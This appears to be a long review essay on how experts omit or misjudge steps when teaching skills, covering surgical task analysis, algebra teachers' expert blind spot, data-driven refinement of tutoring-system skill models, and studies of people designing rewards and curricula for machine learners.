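A pooled list can make the reported omission rate too high. If one surgeon always does something that another never does, the second surgeon's silence counts as an omission even though it accurately describes how he works. Some decisions also arise only with certain patients. The colonoscopy list includes the choice between a hot and a cold snare (wire loops for removing growths), which a surgeon may have no reason to mention if the patient has no growths. A pooled list can also make the rate too low, because it leaves out any step that all the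 surgeons perform without thinking and none of them mentions even when questioned.

### Why practised skills are hard to describe

The usual explanation for these gaps is *automatisation*, the process by which a practised skill comes to need little conscious attention. In an influential account by the psychologist John Anderson, which Jury summarises, a beginner starts with facts and instructions and often talks herself through the task. A learner driver may mutter that if the engine is straining, she should change down a gear. With practice, the instructions turn into rules that link a situation directly to an action. She corrects her mistakes, stops talking to herself, and eventually changes gear while thinking about something else.

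Automatisation is useful because people can hold only a little in mind at once. An expert who no longer has to think about routine steps can attend to what is unusual. But automatisation also makes the skill harder to describe. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali explain in *Expert Blind Spot* that a beginner's deliberate steps leave traces in memory that she can later put into words, while an expert's automated steps are less likely to leave such traces.

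Experts can also describe steps that they didn't take. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, observed researchers of varying expertise as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate, and errors were more frequent for more abstract processes, such as building a mental model of the situation. A false step may be harder for a designer to catch than a missing one, because the description looks complete.

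Sullivan and colleagues go further and write that experts have lost access to the behaviours and decisions they leave out. Their data don't fully support this. They built the checklists from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one surgeon must have been able to describe each item when questioned. The airway experts likewise recalled 11 more steps each with prompting. Experts seem able to recall much of what they leave out when someone prompts them.

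The surgeons may also have said less because they were simplifying the procedure for a beginner, concentrating on the patient, or leaving out steps that seemed too obvious to mention. The colonoscopy checklist includes some steps of this last kind, such as getting the patient's consent and making sure that the equipment works. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule out deliberate simplification by asking for a full account and then, after the procedure, asking what the surgeons might have left out. This makes it less likely that the surgeons were holding back to spare the trainee, but it doesn't show whether they were unable to recall the missing steps or just didn't think of them. Better questions can bring out steps a surgeon didn't think of, but if he can't recall them, someone has to watch him work.

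### Interviewing experts more carefully

*Cognitive task analysis* combines both approaches. It is a family of methods for drawing out the decisions and knowledge behind a skill, and its practitioners typically study documents, observe people at work and then interview them in detail. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe how they did it for the cricothyrotomy:

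1. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately. Each answered questions about the goal of the operation, the equipment, the main steps, when to operate and when not to, the alternatives at each decision, and the standard for success.
2. They turned each transcript into a written procedure and sent it back to that surgeon for correction.
3. They merged the six corrected procedures into one and sent it to all six for another round of changes.
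4. They picked out the critical decisions, combined them with the actions in a checklist, and asked the surgeons to check that too.

The questions about alternatives are meant to uncover decisions that experts otherwise leave out. If a surgeon says "then I put the tube in," the interviewer can ask how she chose the tube and what would have made her choose another. Interviewing the surgeons separately keeps one surgeon's account from influencing the others' before the researchers have recorded them. Jury used a similar procedure with three teachers and had a fourth expert check the combined result.

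Other versions rely less on listing steps. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) describes techniques that she and a colleague published in 1998 for people without training in psychology. The interviewer first draws a simple diagram of the task with the expert, then asks for examples of expertise from the expert's own experience, and finally goes through a simulated incident in depth. Militello reports that a later project used interviews about real cases to train paediatricians to spot sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that it improved both recognition and patients' outcomes. Her assessment is not independent, because she helped develop the methods.

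Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis, and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. Telling experts about their omissions would take less time, but Jury cites work by Feldon in which teachers who knew about gaps in their automatic routines, or had goals for changing them, still failed to change those routines. The effort of making the change occupied their attention while the old routine continued.

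A designer with a complete list must also decide how finely to divide the training. Frerejean and colleagues arrange the results of a task analysis in a hierarchy, with the whole task at the top and its component skills below. In their example, a doctor treating a child who is struggling to breathe has to assess the child's appearance, take a history, examine the child, start treatment and talk to the parents. She may have to do two of these at once, such as calming a parent while listening to the child's chest. Trainees who only practise each skill separately never practise combining them. Frerejean and colleagues therefore recommend starting with simple versions of the whole task and making them harder, with separate practice for the parts that need it. They cite research in which whole-task training carried over better to new situations.

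Designers can use the hierarchy to identify those parts. Some skills, such as operating an instrument, are much the same every time, so learners can repeat them until they become automatic. Others, such as working out a diagnosis, differ from patient to patient and require varied practice. A designer who treats both kinds alike may use repetitive drills to teach a skill that requires judgement.

### Is an unspoken step also untaught?

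The omission studies count what experts say, but trainees also watch, practise and get corrected. Campbell and colleagues tested how much a fuller account affects learning. They randomly assigned 12 medical students and surgical residents to a cricothyrotomy lesson based on the six interviews, and 14 to the usual lesson. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice. Five surgeons then watched each learner operate on a model and scored the result without knowing which lesson the learner had taken.

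On the practical test, learners who had the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 out of 19, and those who had the usual lesson averaged 15.14, a statistically significant difference. The two groups didn't differ significantly on a written test of the actions and decisions. The usual-lesson group still earned 80 percent of the points on the practical test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a step goes untaught whenever an expert fails to mention it while teaching, although the usual lecture included a written step-by-step description.

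The learners' ratings of their own confidence suggest that the gap lay more in decisions than in visible actions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two groups were almost equally confident that they could find the right place to cut (9.00 and 8.86). They differed most on recognising when not to operate, where the interview-based group averaged 9.00 and the other group 5.14. This fits the idea that people can learn actions by watching but need someone to explain the decisions. The evidence is weak, because the ratings don't measure competence and because the table of ratings gives group sizes of 10 and 21 instead of 12 and 14.

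A robot that trains only on rewards for a written list of subtasks can't pick up a missing step by watching, as these trainees could.

Instruction based on cognitive task analysis has a large measured benefit across many studies. A meta-analysis by Colby Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, cited in the neonatal resuscitation paper, puts the effect at a Hedges's g of 0.871. Hedges's g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.871 means the average learner in the task-analysis group does better than about 81 percent of the comparison group. The effect on the practical test in Campbell and colleagues' trial works out to about 1.05.

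The cause of the benefit is less clear. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies changed both the source of the content and the way the lesson presented it. Campbell and colleagues' trial has this problem. The interview-based group had a different script and slides, and a printed aid to use during practice. Their instructor was one of the surgeons whose interviews had shaped the lesson. The scoring checklist also came from those interviews, so this group had in effect studied the items they were scored on. A cleaner trial would give both groups the same kind of slides and printed aid, and vary only whether the content came from an unaided expert or from a task analysis.

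Some of the other evidence has no comparison group. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, includes five such studies of procedural knowledge. All five found that learners knew significantly more after training than before, but almost any competent lesson would have that result.

### Misjudging what learners find hard

Better interviews can recover missing steps, but they can't correct an expert who is wrong about which steps are hard. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, tested such judgements with simple mathematics problems. In one, a waiter earns $81.90 for six hours' work, including $66 in tips, and the student has to find his hourly wage.

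The arithmetic version tells the student what to do: subtract 66 from 81.90 and divide by 6. The algebra version runs in the other direction, from an unknown wage that the waiter multiplies by 6 before adding 66. Each version came in three formats: a story, a description in words with no story ("starting with some number"), and an equation. The algebra equation was x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. High-school students who had taken, or were just finishing, a year of algebra solved these shares of the six problem types:

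| | Story | Words only | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first sample (76 students) | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| Arithmetic, second sample (171 students) | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Algebra, first sample | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Algebra, second sample | 60% | 48% | 29% |

The equations were the hardest format in both samples, and the students' written work suggests why. Given a story problem, more than half "unwound" it by subtracting the tips from the total and then dividing by the hours, which turns an algebra problem into two arithmetic steps. Unwinding and trial-and-error guessing worked about 70 percent of the time, while the algebraic methods taught in class worked about half the time. Students left 30 percent of the algebra equations blank, more than twice the rate for any other type.

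Nathan and Koedinger asked 67 mathematics teachers to rank such problems from easiest to hardest for their students. Most teachers correctly put arithmetic before algebra, but only eight (12 percent) consistently ranked equations as harder than problems in words. Education researchers did somewhat better. Of 35 who volunteered from an online group on algebra teaching, 23 percent consistently ranked equations as hardest.

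Nathan and Koedinger compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of problems in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if agreements and disagreements are equal in number. The teachers' ranking had a τ of 0.61 with the students' results, so the teachers were right about much of what makes a problem hard. Their ranking had a τ of 0.87 with the order of topics in their school district's textbooks, which taught equations first and then applied them to stories.

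In a second study, Nathan and Koedinger surveyed 105 teachers at different levels of school to see whether mathematical training makes these judgements worse, and they reported the results with Alibali. The 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, expected stories and word problems to be easiest, and their ranking correlated with students' performance (τ = 0.73). The 39 high-school teachers' ranking did not correlate with students' performance (τ = 0). These teachers reasoned that equations would be easiest because they were already "pure math", while a story had to be understood and translated first. Nathan and colleagues use the term *expert blind spot* for the tendency of people with advanced knowledge of a subject to assume that beginners will find the expert's own way of organising it the most accessible.

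The contrast is striking, but it rests on only six problem types, which make 15 pairs. Without ties, a τ of 0.73 means that 13 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, and reversing a single pair changes τ by 0.13. The zero also does not describe teachers in general, since the 67 teachers in the first study, who taught grades 7 to 12, did much better. Those 67 were ranking problems for their own students, whereas the test results came from one urban high school. If their own students did find equations easier, some of the apparent errors were accurate judgements about different learners.

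The high-school teachers may also have learned their ranking from textbooks rather than from advanced mathematics. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) offers some evidence against this. Its 48 participants were still training to teach, so they hadn't spent years planning lessons from a textbook. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, whatever their training programme or teaching plans. But the trainees had learned from textbooks at school, and the study didn't assign anyone to take more mathematics, so those who chose advanced courses may already have found equations easy.

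Nathan and colleagues see a similar pattern in the teaching of literature. They cite Pamela Grossman's case studies of six English teachers, all of whom knew their subject well. Three had also completed a teacher-education programme. When the teachers chose readings for an imaginary class of 14- and 15-year-olds, the trained ones took 78 percent from literature for adolescents, while the others took 72 percent from the literary canon. With three people in each group, the difference could easily reflect who chooses to train as a teacher. Still, the result suggests that knowing a subject well doesn't inevitably cause the blind spot.

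Nathan and colleagues' largest example is the "New Math" of the 1950s, when American academics argued for rebuilding school mathematics on the foundations used at university, such as set theory. They blame its failure on mathematicians who assumed that children would understand the subject if they were shown its logical structure. Critics at the time also complained that teachers had too little training in the new material, so the mathematicians' expertise may have been only part of the problem.

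None of these ranking studies shows which order would teach algebra best. Nathan and Koedinger did test whether each student's pattern of successes fitted an order of development in which students master problems in words before equations, and whether it fitted the reverse. In the first sample, 91 percent of students fitted the words-first order and 62 percent fitted the reverse. In the second, the figures were 88 and 46 percent. Many students fitted both, for example because they had solved everything or nothing. Among those who fitted only one, 27 students fitted the words-first order and 5 the reverse in the first sample, compared with 86 and 14 in the second.

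These results come from students near the end of a school year, so they show what the students could do but not how they learned to do it. A class might find story problems easier and still learn more by starting with equations. To find out which works better, someone would have to teach comparable classes in different orders and test them afterwards.

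## Correcting an expert's breakdown with data from learners

A teacher who wrongly expects her students to find equations easy may never discover the mistake, because a class's test scores mix many skills together. Teaching software can record every step each student attempts. Researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, have used these records to test experts' breakdowns of a subject into skills and to correct them, partly by computer.

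The records come from *intelligent tutoring systems*, programs that set a student problems, check each step and offer hints. In *Closing the loop* (2017), Liu and Koedinger define a *knowledge component* as a fact, skill or principle that a student needs in order to succeed at a step. A *knowledge component model* lists the components and matches them to the steps that require them. Here is a small part of one from geometry, before and after a correction:

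| Step | Expert's model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circle's area from its radius | Circle area | Circle area, forwards |
| Find a circle's radius from its area | Circle area | Circle area, backwards |
| Find a triangle's area from its base and height | Triangle area | Triangle area |
| Find a triangle's base from its area and height | Triangle area | Triangle area |

The tutor uses the model to decide what each student practises. After every attempt, it updates its estimate of the probability that she has mastered the component, and it typically stops setting problems on it when the estimate reaches 95 percent. A grain error in the model therefore changes how much she practises. If one component covers two skills, the tutor may stop before she has learned the harder one. If two components cover the same skill, she has to demonstrate it twice.

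### What a learning curve can reveal

A *learning curve* shows how often students make mistakes on each successive chance to use a component. If the component is one skill, errors should fall smoothly with practice. A jagged curve suggests that some steps require something the others don't.

Goldin and Galyardt's *Casting Curves Before Regressions* describes an early case from a tutor for the programming language Lisp. Students' error rate for writing a function's first parameter started at about 30 percent and fell almost to zero with practice. For later parameters, it started at 55 percent and also fell almost to zero. Students began practising later parameters only after several attempts at first ones, so a single curve for "writing parameters" would fall, jump when the later parameters appeared, and fall again.

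People can look for such jumps themselves. *Going Beyond Better Data Prediction to Create Explanatory Models of Educational Data* (Liu and Koedinger, 2017) describes a geometry component called "compose-by-addition", which covered 20 steps in problems about shapes made from simpler shapes. Its curve was bumpy and showed no apparent learning. Koedinger and a colleague examined the steps and found three skills. Some problems had columns that prompted students to find the simpler areas first, some left students to work out that plan alone, and some only required a subtraction. In a later classroom test, students learned more, and more efficiently, from a tutor built on these three skills than from the original tutor.

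### Learning Factors Analysis

Inspecting curves takes time, and the inspector may share the original expert's blind spot. *Learning Factors Analysis*, which Cen, Koedinger and Junker introduced in a 2006 paper of that name, automates much of the work:

1. Researchers supply an existing model, usually an expert's, and a list of factors that might make some steps harder than others. One such factor is whether the student uses a formula forwards or backwards.
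2. The program changes the model slightly. It may split a component in two according to one of the factors, merge two components, or add a component to some steps.
3. It fits a statistical model to the students' answers, using the changed list of components.
4. It checks whether the change improves the predictions, keeps the promising versions, and makes further changes to those.

The statistical model in step 3 is the *Additive Factors Model*. For a step that needs a single component, it has the form

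ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β + γN

where p is the probability that the student gets the step right. The number θ stands for the student's general proficiency, β for how easy the component is, γ for how quickly students learn it, and N for how many times this student has already practised it. With θ at 0, β at −1 and γ at 0.3, the student has a 27 percent chance of success on the first attempt, 62 percent after five attempts and 88 percent after ten.

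If the expert has put two skills into one component, the skills share one β and one γ, so the model predicts equal success on both. Splitting the component gives each skill its own β and γ. But extra numbers make almost any model fit old data better, even when the split is wrong. The program therefore either penalises each extra number or uses *cross-validation*, in which it hides some of the answers, fits the model to the rest and then predicts the hidden ones.

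Koedinger, McLaughlin and Stamper (2012), in *Automated Student Model Improvement*, ran a version of this search on eleven datasets from tutors and educational games, in subjects from mathematics to second-language learning. Their abstract reports better predictions in "at least ten of the eleven cases". Later papers from the same group, including *Interpreting Model Discovery and Testing Generalization to a New Dataset* by Liu, Koedinger and McLaughlin (2014), report that all eleven improved. The two statements are compatible, and one dataset may have improved on only some measures of prediction. "At least ten" is the safer figure to quote.

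The improvements in prediction were very small, but they can still change how much practice a tutor assigns. In *Estimating the benefits of student model improvements on a substantive scale*, Yudelson and Koedinger compared original and corrected models on four datasets. In one geometry dataset, the typical prediction error fell only from 0.240 to 0.239, yet the average practice needed for mastery rose from 8.6 to 10.5 attempts per component. Across the four datasets, the two models' prescriptions differed by 15 to 22 percent. These are calculations from old records, so they don't show that students would have learned more.

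### The hidden square root

The circle-area correction came from the records of 59 students who used a geometry tutor in 1996–97. The expert's model had one component for each shape's area. The search split circle area into forwards problems (finding the area from the radius) and backwards problems (finding the radius from the area), but did not split the other shapes. On their first try, students were correct 80 percent of the time on forwards problems and only 54 percent of the time on backwards problems.

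The program found the split, but people had to work out why it existed. To find a circle's radius from its area, a student has to take a square root, r = √(A/π), and none of the tutor's other backwards area problems required one. Liu and her co-authors concluded that students had trouble knowing when and how to take the root. Someone who does this automatically can easily regard it as part of knowing the formula.

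The old tutor contained only three different problems of this kind, so Liu and colleagues turned to newer records from 82 tenth-grade students. These included 49 problems about finding a circle's radius and 57 about finding a square's side from its area, which also takes a square root. If their explanation was right, squares should show a similar gap. The students' first-try success rates were:

| Shape | Forwards | Backwards |
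|---|---|---|
| Circle | 89% | 72% |
| Square | 86% | 59% |
| Rectangle | 86% | 77% |
| Parallelogram | 85% | 81% |
| Trapezoid | 73% | 72% |
| Triangle | 73% | 72% |

The result for squares is good evidence, because the original search had no such problems to learn from. Rectangles fit less well. Their nine-point gap is about half the gap for circles, and they don't require a square root.

Liu and colleagues also compared several knowledge component models on the new records. Splitting only circles and squares gave the best predictions in cross-validation, narrowly ahead of splitting every shape. Splitting every shape scored best on the Akaike Information Criterion, one of the standard penalised measures. The researchers gave more weight to predictions for unseen problems, since a tutor must choose which problem to set next.

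Taking the square root was not a single skill that students could carry from one shape to another. Every student finished the backwards square problems before starting the backwards circle problems. Their estimated error rate fell to 22 percent by the end of the squares but was 47 percent at the start of the circles. A designer who responded to the discovery by creating one "square root" component would have made a new grain error.

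### Testing the correction in a classroom

Better predictions don't guarantee better teaching, so Liu and Koedinger built two tutors to test the correction at a public high school near Pittsburgh. The control version copied the old tutor as closely as possible, with one component per shape. The redesigned version tracked forwards and backwards problems separately for circles and squares. It also added a hint about the square root and changed the screen to draw attention to it.

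The researchers randomly assigned 115 students in six classes to the two tutors. The students took a 12-question test, used their tutor for three days, and then took the same test with slightly different numbers. The analysis covers the 91 who took both tests and used the tutor at least once.

| | Control (49 students) | Redesigned (42 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 58% | 64% |
| Score after | 73% | 85% |
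| Backwards circle and square problems completed | 5.75 | 13.4 |
| Forwards circle and square problems completed | 12.3 | 11.5 |

The redesigned group's final scores were higher by a statistically significant margin, with a standardised effect size of 0.47. Part of this difference reflects the group's higher starting score, and after adjusting for that, its advantage was about nine percentage points. The advantage was 13 points on the three questions that required a square root and 6 points (not statistically significant) on the other nine, as one would expect if the correction had addressed the hidden skill.

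The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the corrected model, because students with the redesigned tutor also had better hints and completed more circle and square problems, about 25 on average compared with about 18 in the control group. Total time on the tutors was similar, at 112 and 105 minutes. Liu and Koedinger say that copying the program's split without interpreting it would have produced a much more limited redesign, because they wouldn't have known to split the square problems or what the new hints should be about.

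### When the test misses a real skill

With real students, nobody knows the true list of skills, so it is hard to tell how often the search gets a split right. Goldin and Galyardt avoided this by simulating students. In 75 scenarios, the simulated students learned two unrelated skills that the starting model had wrongly merged. The scenarios differed in how quickly students learned and how the tutor mixed the two kinds of problem. The researchers ran each scenario 500 times, with 100 students per run.

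The Additive Factors Model accepted the correct split in about 89 to 92 percent of runs overall, depending on how large an improvement the researchers required. But it did much worse in some scenarios where the two kinds of problem strictly alternated. With the strictest requirement, it accepted the correct split in

- 41 percent of runs when students learned both skills at a normal pace;
- 26 percent when they kept making many mistakes on both, even after practice;
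- 22 percent when they had mostly mastered both before they started.

With 20 students instead of 100, the 41 percent fell to 19 percent. Alternating two similar skills produces a fairly smooth combined curve, without the jump that revealed the second skill in the Lisp tutor.

The model also accepted false splits. In another 15 scenarios there was only one skill, but the model selected two in roughly a fifth to a quarter of runs. This error was most common when the split separated early practice from late practice. Students improve quickly at first and then level off, so the two halves of a single learning curve can look like different skills.

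A newer statistical model, which accounts for each student's recent successes, did much better. With 100 students per run, it accepted more than 99 percent of the true splits and rejected about 95 percent or more of the false ones. The simulated students all had the same ability and never forgot anything, so the error rates on real data could be higher. Goldin and Galyardt suggest re-examining old tests of proposed corrections. If the standard test rejected a split, that is weak evidence that the expert was right to treat the skills as one.

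### Redesigning ordinary lessons

Researchers had usually tried data-driven redesign on lessons that looked likely to benefit. *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Lyu, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) instead tested it on units chosen by topic, four of them from a middle-school mathematics tutor. These units had already gone through several rounds of improvements based on teachers' feedback.

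Records from 103 earlier students still revealed skills the tutor's design had missed. In a unit on reading graphs, some problems required students to estimate a coordinate between two labelled grid lines, but the tutor treated this as looking up a value. In the two equation-solving units, the tutor treated operations with negative terms as no harder than those with positive ones. The data didn't support changing the components of the fourth unit, so the team changed only its tasks, its hints and how the tutor chose problems.

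The team then tested the redesign with 123 students from five schools. Each student used one version of the tutor for three days and the other for the next three, in random order, with tests before, between and after. Among the 95 students in the main analysis, scores rose by 21 percentage points with the original tutor and 20 with the redesigned one, so the redesign made no measurable difference to test results.

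The tutor's own records look more favourable. Students spent more active time on the redesigned version (39 minutes, against 32) and mastered an estimated 7.6 skills instead of 6.0. But the redesigned version covered five more skills, and average mastery of each skill was about the same in both. Lyu and colleagues point out that the tests had no questions on estimating between grid lines, and that six sessions of 20 to 25 minutes gave students little time to master four units. An earlier month-long trial of the same redesign process had found higher test scores. The new result may reflect too little practice, or corrections may help less when researchers don't pick the most promising lessons.

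### Skills that nobody proposed

Learning Factors Analysis (LFA) can only combine factors that people have put on its list. Li, Matsuda and colleagues (2011) write in *A Machine Learning Approach for Automatic Student Model Discovery* that if a better model requires unknown factors, "LFA will not find it." In the circle problems, someone had already thought to distinguish forwards from backwards, and that distinction happened to coincide with the need for a square root. The method is therefore better at correcting grain errors than at finding omissions that nobody suspects.

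Li and colleagues instead used SimStudent, a program that learns algebra from demonstrated steps and feedback. They trained it on 40 problems that real students had used and treated each rule it learned as a knowledge component. It learned one rule for equations such as −3x = 6 and a separate one for equations such as −x = 6. The first equation shows the number to divide by, but in the second the program had to recognise −x as −1x before it could divide.

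Records from 71 real students showed the same difficulty. The students made errors on 28 percent of steps like the first and 72 percent of steps like the second. The human-written model predicted 30 and 33 percent, while the model based on SimStudent's rules predicted 29 and 63 percent. People who know algebra well may no longer notice that they read −x as −1x, so they are unlikely to list it as a factor.

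SimStudent still needed people to supply its basic operations and a tutor to demonstrate steps. Both methods also depend on records of learners attempting the problems where the missing skill matters. In the warehouse, a log of dropped parcels might show that boxes and soft bags need separate training. But if no robot has tested its grip before driving off, splitting and merging the logged steps won't add that step to the list.

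## Experiments with people who design rewards and curricula for machines

The surgeons and mathematics teachers in the earlier studies were explaining skills to people. Someone who designs training for a machine has the advantage of being able to read the reward function, retrain the learner from scratch and try again within the hour. Several research groups have given people a machine learner and a task, then checked the rewards, task orders or feedback the participants chose.

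### Four numbers for a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward function for Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares that has some walls, food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps, and on each one it can move to a neighbouring square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

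The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the values that copy the task metric next to those chosen by participants P25 and P23.

| State | Task metric | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
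| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ninety-seven percent of the participants shaped their rewards, even though copying the task metric would have been enough for every available algorithm to learn.

The 30 participants were 17 PhD students, 12 master's students or advanced undergraduates, and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose the reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while working. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 the smaller grid.

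The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the task metric. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83 percent) passed when food and water were as close together as the game allows. Only 14 passed when food and water were as far apart as possible, so 53 percent of participants had failed to encode the task.

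Some participants may never have seen the hardest layout, because the program drew one of 12 layouts each time they trained an agent, and they tried about four reward functions on average. A reward function that worked in every layout a participant saw could still be wrong in the others, so some of these failures are partly coverage errors.

### Why P25's agent never leaves the water

P25 gave the highest value to being fed and not thirsty and the lowest to being hungry and thirsty. For the two states in between, P25 reasoned that it was better to be only hungry than only thirsty. This is a sensible judgement of which states are promising, since an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat.

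In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, however, the food is nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent drinks and then reaches the food without getting thirsty on the way. On average, a round trip earns:

- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for the walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty;
- 9 × 1 = 9 for eating until thirst returns;
- −0.35 for one step on which it is fed but thirsty;
- 9 × (−1) = −9 for the walk back to the water, hungry and thirsty.

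The trip takes 28 steps and earns 2.35. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time. Most trips also go worse than this one, because the agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. The best policy is therefore to drink forever, which scores zero on the task metric.

Under P23's reward function, the agent's best behaviour depends on the layout. With the food three steps away, a trip for food takes 16 steps and earns 10.85, compared with 8 for staying at the water. With the food nine steps away, the same kind of trip earns 13.55, slightly less than the 14 for staying. P23's agent should therefore eat when the food is three steps away, but drink forever when it is nine steps away.

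Most participants (83 percent) ranked the states by how good they were, as P25 did, and 30 percent noted that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect of accumulated reward the main cause of the invalid designs. But noticing the problem didn't always prevent it. P23 explained aloud that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty might collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23's reward function includes such a reward, although the remark may have come after an earlier attempt.

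P25's four numbers would have been harmless if P25 had kept the task metric as the reward and used them only for potential-based shaping. Each further drink would then have earned 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 instead of 0.3, so the agent would have gained from quenching its thirst but not from standing at the water afterwards. P25 seems to have judged roughly how promising each state was and then rewarded the agent for being there, which is the confusion of value with reward that Marklund and colleagues analysed.

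### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. These practitioners try some values, train an agent, look at what it does and adjust the values. A designer may then choose a reward function that works well only with the algorithm and settings used to test it. The researchers call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely.

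To look for overfitting, the researchers took the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. They tested all of these participants' attempts with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68 percent) had rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. "Much better" meant that the agent was fed for at least 20,000 more steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four more per episode. With the DDQN algorithm, one of P20's early attempts kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, while P20's final choice, with reward values as high as 100, kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

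The 68 percent figure is only a rough measure of overfitting. The test left out each participant's own algorithm, so it doesn't show that the final reward function was better even with that algorithm. And with several attempts and three algorithms per participant, a rejected reward function had many chances to outperform the final one.

Booth and colleagues also tested overfitting without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, using different discount factors and learning rates (how far each experience shifts the learner's estimates), and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The rankings from different settings were barely correlated, with Kendall's τ ranging from 0.04 to 0.12. With the reward values −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, for example, agents were fed for about 6 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

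A smaller test compared four learning algorithms on 107 of the participants' own reward functions. Five of the six pairwise correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth, between PPO and A2C, was 0.25. For both PPO and A2C, the best reward function was the task metric itself.

These rankings don't separate a wrong reward function from one that teaches slowly. An agent that learns the right policy late in training gets a low score, and a lower discount factor can also change which policy is best. Each reward function also had only ten runs per setting, and random variation pulls correlations towards zero. One participant's reward function appeared to give 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 30 runs, the difference was smaller but still large, at about 28 steps against 3.

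Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Their evidence comes from one small world with a known task metric, so the 53 percent failure rate may not apply elsewhere. Professional designers have more time and experience than a student with an hour, but their tasks are harder, and they usually can't compute the best policy to check their work.

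### Putting tasks in order

People with no training in machine learning did fairly well at arranging tasks for a machine. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, for *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*. The learner, a simulated dog, had to obey the command "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects, without knowing what the words meant. A simulated trainer rewarded some of its correct moves and punished some of its wrong ones. The researchers counted how many rewards and punishments the dog needed before it could do the task.

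Participants built a curriculum from 16 practice houses, which ranged from very simple to about as complex as the target. Each house had its own commands, for a total of 94 possible tasks. The target command wasn't among them, but the dog could learn "bag" from one task and "yellow room" from another. Participants then watched the dog train on their curriculum and had to revise it at least once.

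For comparison, Peng and colleagues generated 800 random curricula, 200 each with one, two, three and four tasks. Even these reduced the amount of feedback the dog needed on the target task, and longer ones reduced it more. In the house that the participants were also given, random curricula reduced the total feedback, including feedback on the practice tasks, when the trainer never made mistakes, but few did when a fifth of the trainer's feedback was wrong.

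After excluding 15 people who had rushed or submitted only one-task curricula, the researchers had two curricula from each of 80 participants. With the error-free trainer, the dog needed less total feedback with these curricula than with no curriculum. Compared with the random curricula, they reduced the feedback needed on the target task but increased the total. The participants' curricula averaged 3.4 tasks, while the random ones averaged 2.5. Longer random curricula helped more on the target task, so part of the participants' advantage may come from length rather than from a better choice of tasks.

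The participants did favour certain houses, choosing the simplest ones, which introduced a single idea such as the yellow room, and the complex ones that most resembled the target. Reversing the menu's layout did not significantly change these preferences. In 72.5 percent of the participants' curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, compared with 55.8 percent of the random curricula. The participants' curricula with more of these relevant commands needed less feedback, both on the target task and in total.

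Peng and colleagues then built this habit into the learning algorithm. When the revised dog reached the target house, it initially assumed that the command probably involved the ideas it had practised most. With each of three simulated trainers, it needed less feedback than before to learn from the participants' curricula. The researchers tested the change on the same curricula in which they had found the habit, so curricula from new participants would be a stronger test.

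People also tend to start with clear cases when they choose single examples. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs along a line from least to most graspable and labelled each one graspable or not. They then showed the robot as few of the photographs as they thought it needed, about eight on average.

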